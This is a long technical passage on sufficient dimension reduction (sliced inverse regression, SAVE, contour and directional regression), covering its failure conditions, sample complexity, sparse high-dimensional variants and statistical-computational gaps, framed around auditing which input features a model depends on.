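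Standardizing is essential even for a model with two classes. Suppose that x₂ averages −1 in one class and 1 in the other, and that both x₁ and x₂ have variance 1 within each class. The difference between two inputs from the same class then has variance 2 in each coordinate, so we can't tell from the raw differences that x₂ matters. But x₂ has variance 2 over the whole sample, so after standardization its differences have variance 1, while those of x₁ still have variance 2.

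Li and colleagues prove that this simple version is exhaustive for elliptical inputs if the input differences within the kept pairs vary less in every relevant direction than in every irrelevant one. They also show that this holds when the noise is additive, the variance condition of SAVE holds, and the link meets conditions that roughly require larger steps in a relevant direction to tend to produce larger changes in the response. Increasing functions meet these conditions, and so does x₁², because the changes only have to be larger on average.

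The function sign(x₁x₂) doesn't qualify. For differences between pairs of inputs, the covariance between the first and second coordinates is 2 · (2/π) in the slice y = 1 and −2 · (2/π) in the slice y = −1. These cancel, so the average covariance matrix is 2I, the same as if neither input mattered. Directional regression avoids the cancellation by squaring before it averages. The table shows which methods recover the whole central subspace from unlimited Gaussian data, with fine slices for continuous responses and a small threshold for contour regression.

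| Function | SIR | SAVE | Principal Hessian directions | Directional regression | Simple contour regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| x₁² | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| x₁³ − 3x₁ | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| sign(x₁x₂) | no | yes | yes | yes | no |

General contour regression, from the same paper, applies a stricter test, keeping a pair only if the variance of f along the straight segment between the two inputs is small. With y = x₁², this excludes the pair x₁ = 2 and x₁ = −2, which give the same response even though the function falls to 0 between them. For sign(x₁x₂), a strict threshold leaves mainly pairs in the same quadrant of the (x₁, x₂) plane. Within a quadrant, differences in x₁ and x₂ have variance 2(1 − 2/π), or about 0.73, compared with 2 for irrelevant inputs, so the method finds both directions.

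Liu and Liao (2020), in *Learning functions varying along a central subspace*, prove that the mean squared subspace distance of general contour regression is at most a constant divided by n. They assume that the variance of f along every segment is known exactly. The inputs must also be bounded and have a spherical distribution, and the eigenvalues of relevant and irrelevant directions must differ by at least some gap c₀. Their theorem bounds the chance of a large error for any given n:

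P(dist ≥ t) ≤ p · exp( −q²c₀²nt² / (32R²(36R² + qc₀t)) ),

where R is the largest possible length of an input and q is the share of pairs that pass the test.

A certificate could use this finite-sample bound, but the constants are large. Suppose p = 10, c₀ = 2, one pair in ten passes, and R = √10, the smallest value possible for inputs with variance 1. The bound then requires about 1.5 billion samples to guarantee a distance below 0.1 with 95 percent confidence. In simulations, the squared error fell in proportion to 1/n, so the bound's rate is realistic even if its constants are pessimistic. An auditor would also have to know c₀ and q, which depend on the model.

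The assumption that the variances are known is harder to meet with a fixed sample, since almost no samples lie exactly on a given segment. Liu and Liao use the samples in a narrow tube around the segment, but the share of samples in the tube shrinks exponentially with p. The error they allow for in the estimated variance includes a term proportional to (log n / n)^(1/(p+2)). With a million samples, this factor is 0.39 for p = 10 and 0.90 for p = 100, so extra data barely reduce it. Query access largely removes this obstacle for a noise-free model, because the investigator can evaluate the model at many points along the segment.

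### Features reported although the model ignores them

If the linearity condition fails, Li and colleagues warn, the estimates may converge to directions outside the central subspace. Let x₁ be standard Gaussian and let

x₂ = 0.6(x₁² − 1)/√2 + 0.8ε,

where ε is independent standard Gaussian noise. Both inputs have mean zero and variance 1, and their correlation is exactly zero, so standardization changes nothing. Now let the model be f = x₁. The expected value of x₂ in a thin slice at x₁ = t is 0.6(t² − 1)/√2, which is 1.27 at t = 2 and −0.42 at t = 0. The SIR matrix is

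M = diag(1, 0.36).

The second eigenvalue should be zero, since f ignores x₂, but it is 0.36 because x₂ depends nonlinearly on x₁. As the sample grows, the estimate converges to 0.36, and a test of whether the eigenvalue is zero would reject more strongly. An auditor would wrongly conclude that the model relies on x₂, although a few queries that changed x₂ alone would show no effect.

If the auditor knew that r = 1, SIR would still return the right direction here, but it would not for f = x₁². The slice means of x₁ are then zero, while those of x₂ are the same function of x₁² as before, so M = diag(0, 0.36). SIR therefore returns x₂ and gives no weight to x₁, the only input the model uses.

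Methods based on variances can fail where SIR succeeds. Let x₂ = x₁ξ, where ξ is independent standard Gaussian noise. The mean of x₂ given x₁ is always zero, so the linearity condition holds for f = x₁ and SIR gives the right answer. But the variance of x₂ given x₁ is x₁², which is not constant. With fine slices the SAVE matrix is diag(1, 2), so SAVE returns the irrelevant input x₂ when used to estimate a single direction.

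Two tools can help an investigator guard against such errors with a fixed sample. Duan and Li (1991), in *Slicing Regression*, bound the bias of slicing estimates when the inputs are not elliptical. The bias is small when the inputs are nearly elliptical, and the bound suggests an index of how far they depart from it. Leeb (2013), in *On the conditional distributions of low-dimensional projections from high-dimensional data*, recommends a diagnostic due to Li. For a given direction b, it finds the direction a for which the average of aᵀz is the most nonlinear function of bᵀz. Applied to b = (1, 0) in the first example, it would reveal the curve.

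Passing a check of the linearity condition at the estimated subspace is weaker evidence, because the condition can still fail at the true central subspace. This happens when any number of independent Gaussian inputs are added to the first example. The true central subspace is the line along x₁, where the condition fails, but SIR still returns the plane of x₁ and x₂. The condition holds for that plane because the other inputs all have expected value zero given x₁ and x₂.

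### Most directions, but not necessarily the right one

A theorem by Hall and Li (1993), in *On almost Linearity of Low Dimensional Projections from High Dimensional Data*, is the usual reason for not worrying much about the linearity condition. For standardized inputs and a unit vector b, they measure nonlinearity by

‖E[z | bᵀz = t]‖² − t².

This is the squared length of the part of the expected input perpendicular to b, and it is zero for every t exactly when the condition holds for b. Hall and Li draw b uniformly at random from all directions and show that, under mild conditions on the inputs, this quantity approaches zero in probability as p grows. They also extend the result to several random directions, which SIR requires when r is above one.

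A typical direction in high dimension spreads its weight over many inputs, so its value gives little information about any one of them. In the first example, the expected value of x₂ given x₁ follows a curve with coefficient 0.6. Suppose we add 98 independent Gaussian inputs, so that p = 100, and condition on a random direction instead of x₁. That direction typically gives x₁ a squared weight of about 1/100, and the coefficient falls to roughly 0.006.

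Leeb proves that the variance condition that SAVE and directional regression need also holds approximately for most directions when p is large. In both theorems, "most" means that the share of exceptional directions on the sphere goes to zero as p grows. But as Leeb stresses, the estimators need the conditions for one particular subspace, and the theorems don't rule out that this subspace is among the exceptions.

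This gap is serious for an auditor because the directions of most interest, such as a shortcut consisting of one or a few features, are highly unusual. If p = 100, fewer than one random direction in a quadrillion has even half of its squared weight on x₁. The linearity condition could therefore fail for every direction dominated by a single feature and still hold approximately for nearly all directions. The model f = x₁ with 98 independent inputs added is an example: the SIR matrix is diag(1, 0.36, 0, …, 0), and SIR still reports x₂. Training also favors directions that help predict the label, and these may well be the ones along which the data form clusters or curves.

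Leeb notes that the error from treating a nearly linear relationship as linear typically becomes apparent once n is no longer small relative to p. More samples reduce SIR's random error but not this bias. The theorem gives no explicit bound on the bias for a given p, so an auditor can't include it in a confidence statement.

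## How many samples inverse regression needs

When the linearity and coverage conditions hold and the number of inputs p stays fixed, SIR's error shrinks at the rate 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many samples. *On the Structural Dimension of Sliced Inverse Regression* (Huang, Tian and Lin, 2023) reports that work from the early 1990s established this rate even for slices of only two samples.

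Slices of only two samples work, even though each slice's mean is very noisy, because the noise averages out over the n/2 slices. The version of the estimator in *A convex formulation for high-dimensional sparse sliced inverse regression* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2018) sorts the samples by response and takes the difference between the inputs in each pair of neighbors. These differences estimate how much the inputs vary among samples with nearly the same response. Subtracting that variation from the overall covariance leaves the covariance of the slice means.

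### When the number of inputs grows with the sample

The 1/√n rate leaves out how the error depends on p. A case with two slices shows the dependence. Let the inputs be independent standard Gaussians, let y = x₁ + ε with standard Gaussian noise ε, and cut the data into two equal slices. SIR then returns the direction of the difference between the two slice means. Half this difference is about 0.56 in the x₁ coordinate. In every other coordinate it is pure noise with variance 1/n, and the p − 1 noise terms together have a squared length of about p/n. Since 0.56² is about 0.32, the share of the estimated direction's squared weight that falls on irrelevant inputs is roughly

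(p/n) / (p/n + 0.32).

With a hundred samples per input, this share is 3 percent and the estimate is 10 degrees from the truth. With ten samples per input the angle is 29 degrees, and with one it is 61 degrees. Only the ratio of samples to inputs matters, so a million samples with a million inputs give no better an estimate than a thousand samples with a thousand inputs.

Lin and colleagues prove that SIR is consistent if p/n tends to zero, provided that the inputs have light tails, no direction has a variance near zero or infinity, and the average input given the response varies little within a thin slice. Huang and colleagues later showed that a weaker form of the last requirement is enough, and that it holds under mild continuity and moment conditions. For standard Gaussian inputs and r = 1, Lin and colleagues also prove that if p/n tends to a positive number, the expected angle between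 the estimate and the truth stays above a positive constant, however large n becomes.

They simulated the model y = x₁ + ε with ten slices and n = 200, varying p/n from 0.01 to 4. The average angle rose steadily with p/n and approached zero as p/n did. They also held p/n at six values between 0.1 and 4 while p grew, and each time the average angle settled at a positive value. The inputs in these runs had identity covariance. If the covariance matrix has to be estimated and p exceeds n, SIR also can't standardize the inputs, because the sample covariance matrix has no inverse.

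A poor estimate of the direction can still help identify which inputs matter. With p = n = 200 in the two-slice example, about 76 percent of the squared weight falls on irrelevant inputs, but it is spread over 199 of them. The largest share for any one of them is typically about 3 percent, compared with 24 percent for x₁. If the investigator knows that few inputs matter, setting the small weights to zero removes most of the error.

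### The best possible rate when few inputs matter

Suppose that only s of the p inputs have nonzero weight. Lin, Li and colleagues (2017), in *On the Optimality of Sliced Inverse Regression in High Dimensions*, ask how well any method can do in this case when the inputs are independent standard Gaussians. They measure error by adding up the squared entries of P − P̂, the difference between the true and estimated projection matrices. For r = 1, this is twice the square of the subspace distance. The minimax rate is the smallest error that any estimator can guarantee on average for every model in a class, up to a constant factor. Here it is

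(rs + s log(ep/s)) / (nλ),

where e ≈ 2.718 and λ measures the strength of the signal. The paper proves that this rate is optimal for r = 1, and for larger r as long as r and λ stay fixed. Huang and colleagues extend it to growing r and to inputs with an unknown covariance matrix, in the case where λ is very small.

λ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of E[x | y], which SIR estimates from the slice means. If the inputs have variance 1 in every direction, the eigenvalue for a direction is the fraction of the inputs' variance along that direction that y explains, and λ is this fraction for the relevant direction where it is smallest. If y = bᵀx + ε, where b has length 1 and the noise has variance σ², then λ = 1/(1 + σ²). When the signal and noise have equal variance, λ = 0.5.

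Take p = 10,000 inputs, of which s = 10 matter through a single combination, with λ = 0.5. The numerator of the rate is

10 + 10 · log(1,000e) ≈ 89,

and a squared error of 0.05, which corresponds to an angle of 9 degrees, requires

n ≈ 89 / (0.5 · 0.05) ≈ 3,600

samples, up to a constant. Someone who already knew the ten relevant inputs would need only about 400 of these to estimate the weights. The other 3,200 are the price of not knowing which inputs matter. This price grows slowly with p: for a million inputs, the total rises only to about 5,400.

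Without sparsity, the rate is r(p − r)/(nλ), which plain SIR attains. The same accuracy then takes about 400,000 samples, over a hundred times as many as with sparsity. These figures are not reliable sample sizes for an audit, because the proofs don't specify the constants.

A response without noise can also have a small λ. For y = (bᵀx − 0.1)², λ is only about 0.02, because the function is almost symmetric around the average input and the slice means barely differ. The formula then gives about 90,000 samples instead of 3,600. Replacing the 0.1 with 0 makes the eigenvalue for this direction zero, so λ measures how close a model is to violating the coverage condition. The minimax rate is for the hardest model with a given λ, so another method may do better on a particular model; SAVE, for example, would easily detect this function.

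### Sparse methods that a computer can run

To prove the rate, Lin, Li and colleagues use an estimator that runs SIR on every possible set of s inputs with half the data, then picks the best set with the other half. For 10 inputs out of 10,000, there are about 3 × 10³³ sets, too many to search. Practical methods replace the search with a faster procedure, and each needs additional assumptions.

Diagonal thresholding, which Lin and colleagues proposed in the paper on consistency, computes the variance of each input's mean across slices, discards the inputs for which this variance is below a threshold, and runs SIR on the rest. The threshold is the largest such variance among randomly generated artificial inputs, since a real input whose variance is no larger could be noise. For independent Gaussian inputs and r = 1, the method attains the minimax rate as long as s is small enough compared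 with p.

With correlated inputs, the method also needs a good estimate of the full covariance matrix, and Lin and colleagues assume that each input is correlated with only a few others. They also assume that if an input's mean changes with the response at all, it changes by more than a minimum amount. In their simulations, the number of inputs hardly affected the error. For a model with nine relevant inputs and r = 2, the average distance between the estimated and true planes at n = 2,000 was 0.163 with 500 inputs and 0.164 with 3,000, on a scale where perpendicular planes are at distance 2. An older penalized version of SIR returned planes perpendicular to the true one whenever p was at least n.

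Tan and colleagues instead optimize over all inputs at once. They look for a matrix that agrees with the slice means as well as possible, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which pushes the rows of irrelevant inputs to zero. A projection matrix has to satisfy constraints that make this search hard, so they relax the constraints until the problem is convex and any local optimum is also a global one. The method doesn't invert the sample covariance matrix or assume that most correlations are zero. Its guarantee is weaker, however: the squared error is at most a constant times

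s² log p / (nλ²).

In the worked example, this amounts to about 74,000 samples, twenty times the minimax figure, with constants ignored in both cases. The probability that the bound fails depends on s and p but not on n, so collecting more data doesn't raise the confidence level.

Zhang, Wu and Chen (2023), in *Optimal Sparse Sliced Inverse Regression via Random Projection*, run SIR on many random subsets of k inputs. They divide the subsets into groups, select the subset with the strongest signal in each group, and score every input by its weight in the selected subsets. They then run SIR on only the inputs with the highest scores. If the number of inputs kept is close to s, the squared error is of order s log p / n, nearly the minimax rate. This result requires the relevant inputs to have weights of similar size. For correlated inputs, the paper also assumes without proof that certain factors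 of the covariance matrix can be estimated accurately.

Two further conditions make this guarantee hard to use. First, n must exceed a constant times k s² log p / λ², where k is at least s. In the worked example this is 37,000 times the constant, so the fast rate applies only to samples much larger than the rate alone suggests. Second, the theorem's bound on the probability of failure drops below one only if the number of groups exceeds about 50p² log p, or 46 billion for 10,000 inputs. The paper reports that the algorithm works well over a wide range of settings, but the theorem doesn't cover runs of a practical size.

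### Finding the subspace and finding the inputs

An accurate estimate of the subspace can still give the wrong list of features. If the true direction is (1, 0.1), the estimate (1, 0) has a squared error of only 0.02 but omits x₂. An equally close estimate can also include a feature that the model ignores.

When the relevant inputs have equal weights, an accurate enough estimate of the subspace also identifies those inputs. In the worked example, each of the ten relevant inputs would have a weight of √0.1, or 0.316. A squared error below 0.05 means a subspace distance below 0.158, so a cutoff at 0.158 would separate the estimated weights of the relevant inputs, which are all above it, from those of the irrelevant ones, which are all below it. Neykov, Lin and Liu (2015), in *Signed Support Recovery for Single Index Models in High-Dimensions*, study the equal-weight case for independent Gaussian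 inputs and r = 1. They show that a sample of order s log(p − s) is necessary and sufficient for finding the relevant inputs. Every algorithm fails at least half the time when the sample is smaller than a small multiple of s log(p − s), while diagonal thresholding succeeds with probability approaching one when it exceeds a larger multiple.

Real models rarely give their features equal weights, and a feature with a tenth of the average weight is much harder to find. Correlation between inputs causes a separate problem for diagonal thresholding, because the inputs that pass the screen may not be the relevant ones. Let x₁ and x₂ have variance 1 and correlation 0.6, and let y = x₂ − 0.6x₁. The correlation between x₁ and y is zero, so x₁ fails the screen although the model uses it. The method still recovers the right direction, because multiplying (0, 1) by the inverse covariance matrix gives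 a multiple of (−0.6, 1). But an auditor who assumed that the model uses only the inputs that pass the screen would miss x₁.

Tan and colleagues tested their method in simulations with 150 inputs, three of them relevant. In a linear model with 100 samples, it found 96 percent of the relevant inputs but also selected 6 percent of the irrelevant ones, so a typical list contained all three relevant inputs and about nine irrelevant ones. With 200 samples, the number of irrelevant inputs fell to about five.

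Fewer samples than inputs can also be enough without sparsity. Cook, Forzani and Rothman (2012), in *Estimating Sufficient Reductions of the Predictors in Abundant High-Dimensional Regressions*, consider problems in which most inputs carry some information, such as predicting the protein content of grain from how much infrared light it reflects at many wavelengths. They estimate the reduced inputs Bᵀx for a new sample directly, without studying the subspace, and prove consistency in several settings where p exceeds n. The errors in many small contributions tend to cancel. This is good for prediction but of little help to an auditor asking about one wavelength, since removing that wavelength would hardly change the result.

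### Choosing the number of directions

The discussion so far assumes that r is known. In linear reduction, r equals the number of nonzero eigenvalues of a matrix (*Supervised Laplacian embedding*, 2026). To estimate r from data, one has to decide which estimated eigenvalues are larger than noise alone would produce.

Li's original paper on SIR does this with a sequence of tests. For Gaussian inputs, if r = k, then n times the sum of the p − k smallest eigenvalues approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (p − k)(H − k − 1) degrees of freedom, where H is the number of slices. One tests k = 0, then k = 1, and so on, and stops at the first value that the test doesn't reject. With p = 10, H = 5 and n = 1,000, the test of k = 1 at the 5 percent level rejects if the nine smallest eigenvalues add up to more than 0.040. If there is a second direction with an eigenvalue of 0.01, the test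 detects it only about a third of the time. The chosen r is therefore closer to a lower bound than to an estimate with an error bar, and even the lower bound depends on the linearity condition. (Testing whether particular features have no effect is a different problem.)

Another approach adds inputs known to be irrelevant. *A unified generalization of inverse regression via adaptive column selection* (2024) appends five columns of random noise to the data before computing the eigenvectors. An eigenvector that reflects a real direction gives these columns almost no weight, while one that reflects only noise can give them much more. The paper states that this method is consistent for Gaussian inputs whenever the error in the estimated matrix vanishes, which can happen even when p is large. Tan and colleagues noted in 2018 that the older methods, including sequential tests and the bootstrap,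 don't carry over directly to large p.

Cross-validation instead chooses the dimension r by prediction error. Tan and colleagues estimate the subspace on part of the data for several candidate dimensions, predict the remaining responses from the reduced inputs, and keep the dimension with the smallest error. *Golden Ratio-Based Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (2024) adds a penalty for each extra direction and proves that the chosen dimension equals r with probability approaching one. The proof uses the fact that the excess prediction error tends to zero if the chosen dimension is at least r, but stays above some positive number if it is lower.

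In the function x₁ + 0.001 sin x₃, leaving out x₃ raises the mean squared error by only about 4 × 10⁻⁷. The method chooses two directions only once the penalty is smaller than this, and the penalty shrinks so slowly that this takes more than 100 trillion samples. Until then, the method returns r = 1 and x₃ appears irrelevant. For an auditor, setting r too low is more dangerous than setting it too high, because every feature that enters only through the omitted directions will look irrelevant. Setting r too high adds an arbitrary direction and raises false alarms, but further checks can dismiss them.

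Prediction-based methods may also estimate a smaller subspace. *Model-Agnostic and Uncertainty-Aware Dimensionality Reduction in Supervised Learning* (2026) proves that under squared loss, its criterion targets the dimension of the central mean subspace, so it doesn't count directions that affect only the spread of the response.

### Why each further direction costs so much

Most published experiments with SIR have r of at most 4, and practitioners have known since the 1990s that it often fails beyond that. Huang and colleagues explain this by showing that λ falls as r grows. For Gaussian inputs, under a mild condition on the slices, λ is at most a constant times log(r)/r, whatever the link. Only specially constructed links come near this limit. For links drawn at random from a standard family of smooth functions (a Gaussian process), λ is almost always below a constant times exp(−θr) for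 some positive θ. Combined with the minimax rate, this means the number of samples typically has to grow at least like rp · exp(θr). The bound applies to every estimator that has to work for all models with such a small λ, so no algorithm can avoid it without further assumptions about the link.

One of their examples has 15 independent Gaussian inputs and the response

y = x₁ + exp(x₂) + log(|x₃ + 1| + 1) + sin x₄ + arctan x₅ + 0.01ε.

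The noise was negligible and r = 5. With 80 million samples and ten slices, the five largest eigenvalues averaged about 0.85, 0.1, 0.0003, 0.00001 and 0.0000003. The squared error was 1.83, very close to the 1.82 (2 · 10/11) expected from finding four directions perfectly and choosing the fifth at random. Using more slices didn't help.

The eigenvalues are small because most of the terms tend to increase with y. The averages of several inputs therefore rise together as y rises, and the slice means lie close to a single line. SIR can distinguish the remaining directions only by how the slice means curve away from that line. An input can still have a substantial effect on the output when the eigenvalues are small. Raising x₅ from −1 to 1 while holding the other inputs fixed adds π/2 (about 1.57) to the output, whatever the values of the others.

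## Dependencies that efficient algorithms need far more data to find

SIR, SAVE and directional regression use only the means and variances of the inputs within each slice, so they miss directions that affect the response without changing those means or variances. Finding such directions requires higher moments, and the number of samples needed then grows as a higher power of p, the number of inputs. Far fewer samples are enough to determine the subspace, but nobody knows a fast algorithm that can find it from so few. Unless stated otherwise, the inputs below are independent standard Gaussians.

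### Trying every subspace

Exhaustive search over a fine grid of candidate subspaces is too slow to run even when r = 1. With p = 100, a grid that has a line within distance 0.1 of every direction needs more than 10¹⁰⁰ lines.

But the search would not need many samples. Each new sample cuts the chance that a given wrong line looks as good as the right one by a roughly constant factor, so the number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of lines. That logarithm is proportional to p for any fixed r and accuracy. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) proves that for r = 1, on the order of p/δ² samples are enough to reach distance δ.

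An algorithm counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of p and n. A statistical-computational gap is a range of sample sizes at which exhaustive search would succeed but no known efficient algorithm does.

### Hermite polynomials and the two exponents

The size of the gap depends on the link, through its expansion in Hermite polynomials. The first four are

H₁(t) = t, H₂(t) = t² − 1, H₃(t) = t³ − 3t, H₄(t) = t⁴ − 6t² + 3.

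If t is standard Gaussian, each Hermite polynomial Hₖ with k ≥ 1 averages zero, and so does the product of any two different ones. Any link function g with finite variance is a constant plus a weighted sum of these polynomials, and the weight on Hₖ is E[g(t)Hₖ(t)]/k!.

For r = 1, the information exponent is the lowest degree k ≥ 1 at which the average of y·Hₖ(bᵀx) is nonzero, where b is the true direction. Linear regression finds b when the exponent is 1, and the method of principal Hessian directions finds it when the exponent is 2.

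A higher exponent makes the direction harder to find because a poor guess gives almost no signal. If a guess has cosine m with the true direction, the average of y·Hₖ along the guess is mᵏ times its value along the true direction. With p = 10,000, a random guess typically has a cosine of about 0.01, so a degree-1 signal shrinks to a hundredth of its full size and a degree-3 signal to a millionth. Measuring an average that small directly would take about 10¹² samples. Methods that combine all the third-order averages need only about 10⁶, which is still a hundred times p.

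The information exponent depends on how one records the response. Take the cubic link y = x₁³ − 3x₁, whose information exponent is 3. The average of

y·x₁ = x₁⁴ − 3x₁²

is zero because two contributions cancel. The product is negative when |x₁| is below √3, which happens 92 percent of the time, and positive otherwise. The positive cases are rarer, but their responses are larger. Replacing y with its sign gives every sample the same weight and breaks the tie, which is why SIR succeeds on this link with only two slices. The transformed response therefore has information exponent 1, and order p samples are enough. Squaring y would lower the exponent only to 2.

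The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the response can achieve. Equivalently, it is the lowest degree of a polynomial in the input whose average changes with the response. Damian and colleagues introduced the exponent and proved the equivalence. For polynomial links, the exponent is 2 if the polynomial is even and 1 otherwise, so no polynomial link is hard in this sense, whatever its degree. SIR finds the direction when the exponent is 1, and directional regression finds it when the exponent is 1 or 2.

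Their example of a smooth link with a higher exponent is

y = x₁² exp(−x₁²),

for which it is 4. Almost every response comes from two values of x₁², one below 1 and one above. A response of 0.271, for instance, means that x₁² is either 0.406 or 2. Under a Gaussian, these occur about 63 and 37 percent of the time, and the average of x₁² is exactly 1. The same balance holds at every other response, so the variance of x₁ is 1 in every slice, and its mean is zero by symmetry. Only the fourth moment changes: x₁⁴ averages 1.59 at this response and 1 at the largest possible one.

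A small change in the link can break this balance. If the link is x₁² exp(−1.1x₁²) instead, the largest responses come from x₁² near 0.91, so the variance of x₁ in that slice is no longer 1 and the exponent falls to 2. The number of samples needed falls more gradually than the exponent. For an exponent of 2, that number is of order p divided by the mean squared change in the standardized second moment. If that change is typically 0.01 and p = 10,000, the number is of order 10⁸, the same as for an exponent of 4.

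### A dependence on three inputs that no pair reveals

Let y = sign(x₁x₂x₃), which is 1 when an even number of the three inputs are negative and −1 otherwise. Whatever the values of x₁ and x₂, x₃ is equally likely to be positive or negative, so y is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Any pair of inputs is therefore independent of y. In both slices, y = 1 and y = −1, every input has mean 0 and variance 1 and every pair has covariance 0, so SIR, SAVE, principal Hessian directions and directional regression all find nothing. Transforming y can't help, because y has only two values.

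The third moment does change with the response:

E[x₁x₂x₃ | y] = y · (2/π)^(3/2) ≈ 0.51y.

An algorithm can use this by averaging y·xᵢxⱼxₖ over the data for every triple of inputs, with the Hermite correction where an index repeats. With unlimited data, the only nonzero entries in this p × p × p array are the six orderings of (1, 2, 3), each equal to 0.51. The algorithm then reshapes the array into a matrix A with one row per input and p² columns. The product AAᵀ has 0.52 in the diagonal entries for x₁, x₂ and x₃ and zeros everywhere else, so its three leading eigenvectors span all three directions. If the three directions are combinations of many features, AAᵀ rotates with them and the eigenvectors still span the right subspace.

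The generative exponent of this function is 3, and an efficient algorithm needs order p^(3/2) samples, or a million for p = 10,000.

An auditor who knows that the three directions are single features can do much better. There are 1.7 × 10¹¹ triples among 10,000 features, few enough for a computer to compare sign(xᵢxⱼxₖ) with the response for each one. The sign for the right triple always matches the response, while the sign for any other triple matches with probability ½ on each sample. After 60 samples, the chance that any wrong triple has matched every time is below one in a million. This method does not work when the directions are combinations of many features, or when the response depends on a larger set of single features, because there are too many such sets to check one by one.

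### Recovering the subspace in steps

When r is above one, some directions may become visible only after others are known. Consider

y = x₁ · sign(x₂x₃).

At first, second moments identify only x₁, because x₁² = y². The covariance of x₂ and x₃ given y is zero, since a response of 2 can come from x₁ = 2 with x₂x₃ positive or from x₁ = −2 with x₂x₃ negative. Once x₁ is known, y/x₁ gives the sign of x₂x₃, and second moments identify the other two directions. Neither step uses a moment above the second. An auditor who saw only the sign of y would face the three-way parity again and would need third moments.

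In *The Generative Leap*, Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025) extend the generative exponent to such cases. At each step, they treat the input's projection on the directions already found as part of the response. The size of the step, or leap, is the lowest degree of a polynomial in the remaining directions whose average changes with this extended response. The exponent k of the whole model is the largest leap, which is 2 in this example.

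Their algorithm carries out these steps with a matrix much like AAᵀ:

1. For each sample i, compute the array of degree-k Hermite polynomials of the inputs and reshape it into a p × p^(k−1) matrix Φᵢ.
2. Average K(yᵢ, yⱼ)ΦᵢΦⱼᵀ over all pairs of different samples, where K is close to 1 for similar responses and close to 0 for very different ones.
3. Add the leading eigenvectors to the estimated subspace.
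4. Append each input's projection on this subspace to its response, and repeat with fresh samples.

The function K in effect averages over infinitely many transformations of the response, so there is no need to know which one is best. The method also leaves out the pairs i = j, because those terms contain mostly noise. Including them would raise the number of samples needed to order p^((2k−1)/3), which for k = 3 and p = 10,000 is 4.6 million instead of 1 million.

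The theorem guarantees a subspace distance of at most δ, with probability approaching one as p grows, if

n ≥ C · (p^(k/2)/δ + p/δ²).

For a fixed accuracy, the sample size is therefore of order p^max(1, k/2). The table gives this order for p = 10,000.

| Exponent k | Examples | Order of n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁³ − 3x₁ | 10⁴ |
| 2 | x₁², sign(x₁x₂), x₁ · sign(x₂x₃) | 10⁴ |
| 3 | sign(x₁x₂x₃) | 10⁶ |
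| 4 | sign(x₁x₂x₃x₄), x₁² exp(−x₁²) | 10⁸ |

The constant C depends on the link but not on p, so an auditor who doesn't know the link can't turn the theorem into a confidence statement. C may also be very large. In one of the paper's examples, the response is the sum of the squares of the first r − 1 relevant inputs plus the sign of the product of all r. The first step finds the subspace spanned by the r − 1 directions but not the directions themselves, because rotating them within that subspace leaves the sum of squares unchanged. The second step needs the right rotation, so the paper conjectures that C grows exponentially with r.

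### Which models have an exponent of at most 2

*The Generative Leap* proves that the exponent is at most 2 for several large classes of functions:

- polynomials in the r relevant combinations;
- intersections of half-spaces, which are classifiers that output 1 only if several linear inequalities all hold;
- continuous piecewise linear functions, including neural networks of any depth built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero.

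For a ReLU network that depends on few combinations of its inputs, order p samples are therefore enough. This result is about the network's numerical score and need not hold for the yes/no decision based on it. Take the score

sign(x₁x₂x₃) · min(|x₁|, |x₂|, |x₃|),

which is continuous and piecewise linear. A score of 2 is possible only if all three inputs are at least 2 in size, so their variances in that slice are at least 4, and SAVE finds all three directions. The sign of this score is the three-way parity. With p = 10,000, recording the decision instead of the score raises the order of n from 10⁴ to 10⁶.

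Even with the score, C can be large enough to make the exponent misleading. A ReLU network can approximate the three-way parity by rising steeply from −1 to 1 in a thin region around each boundary. The network's exponent is at most 2, but a sample with no inputs in those regions is indistinguishable from a sample from the parity.

For any non-constant function σ with finite variance, σ(Θᵀz) has an exponent of at most 2 for almost every r × r matrix Θ, where z is the vector of relevant inputs. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes models with exponents above 2 as typically fine-tuned and unstable, with parities as the notable exception. However, the special cases that "almost every" leaves out include a parity of single, independent features, one of the cases an auditor would care about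 most.

Models near a special case also need many samples. Suppose the three directions in the parity have pairwise cosines of 0.1 (angles of 84 degrees) instead of being perpendicular. The slice means are then nonzero, so SIR can find one direction. But their length is only about 0.09, so with p = 10,000 SIR needs about 1.3 million samples before even half of the squared weight of its estimated direction lies in the true subspace. This is no better than the exact parity, which needs about a million.

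### What the lower bound proves

*The Generative Leap* also proves a lower bound for methods that test whether any directions remain to be found by computing a polynomial of the data. The bound applies to polynomials of degree up to a multiple of (log p)², which is enough to cover moment estimates and many methods based on eigenvectors. If n is smaller than p^(k/2) by any fixed power of p, no such polynomial can reliably distinguish data from the model from data in which the response is independent of the remaining directions. Estimating the directions would also reveal that they exist, so these methods can't estimate them either. For r = 1, Damian and colleagues had proved a similar bound for statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages.

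More computation can replace some of the samples, but the computation grows much faster than the number of samples falls. According to the single-index paper, methods based on polynomials of degree D need about p^(k/2)/D^(k/2−1) samples and take about p^D steps. For k = 4 and p = 10,000, reducing the sample from 10⁸ to 10⁷ requires D = 10, which takes about 10⁴⁰ steps.

To conclude from the theorem that every efficient algorithm fails, one must assume the low-degree conjecture, which Samuel Hopkins formulated in 2018. According to this conjecture, when low-degree polynomials fail on a sufficiently noisy and symmetric problem, all efficient algorithms fail.

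The noise requirement matters for audits because a trained model's output usually has no noise. The survey *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) warns that noiseless problems can have efficient solutions that low-degree polynomials miss. In the parity problem, for example, y is the sign of the product of an unknown set of features, and each sample gives one linear equation in zeros and ones about which features belong to the set. Gaussian elimination solves these equations with slightly more than p samples, however large the set is. For a parity of ten features out of 10,000, it needs only a little over 10,000 samples, while the order p^(k/2) is 10²⁰. It fails if a small share of the responses are wrong. For some noise-free models with periodic links, algorithms based on integer lattices also beat the bound.

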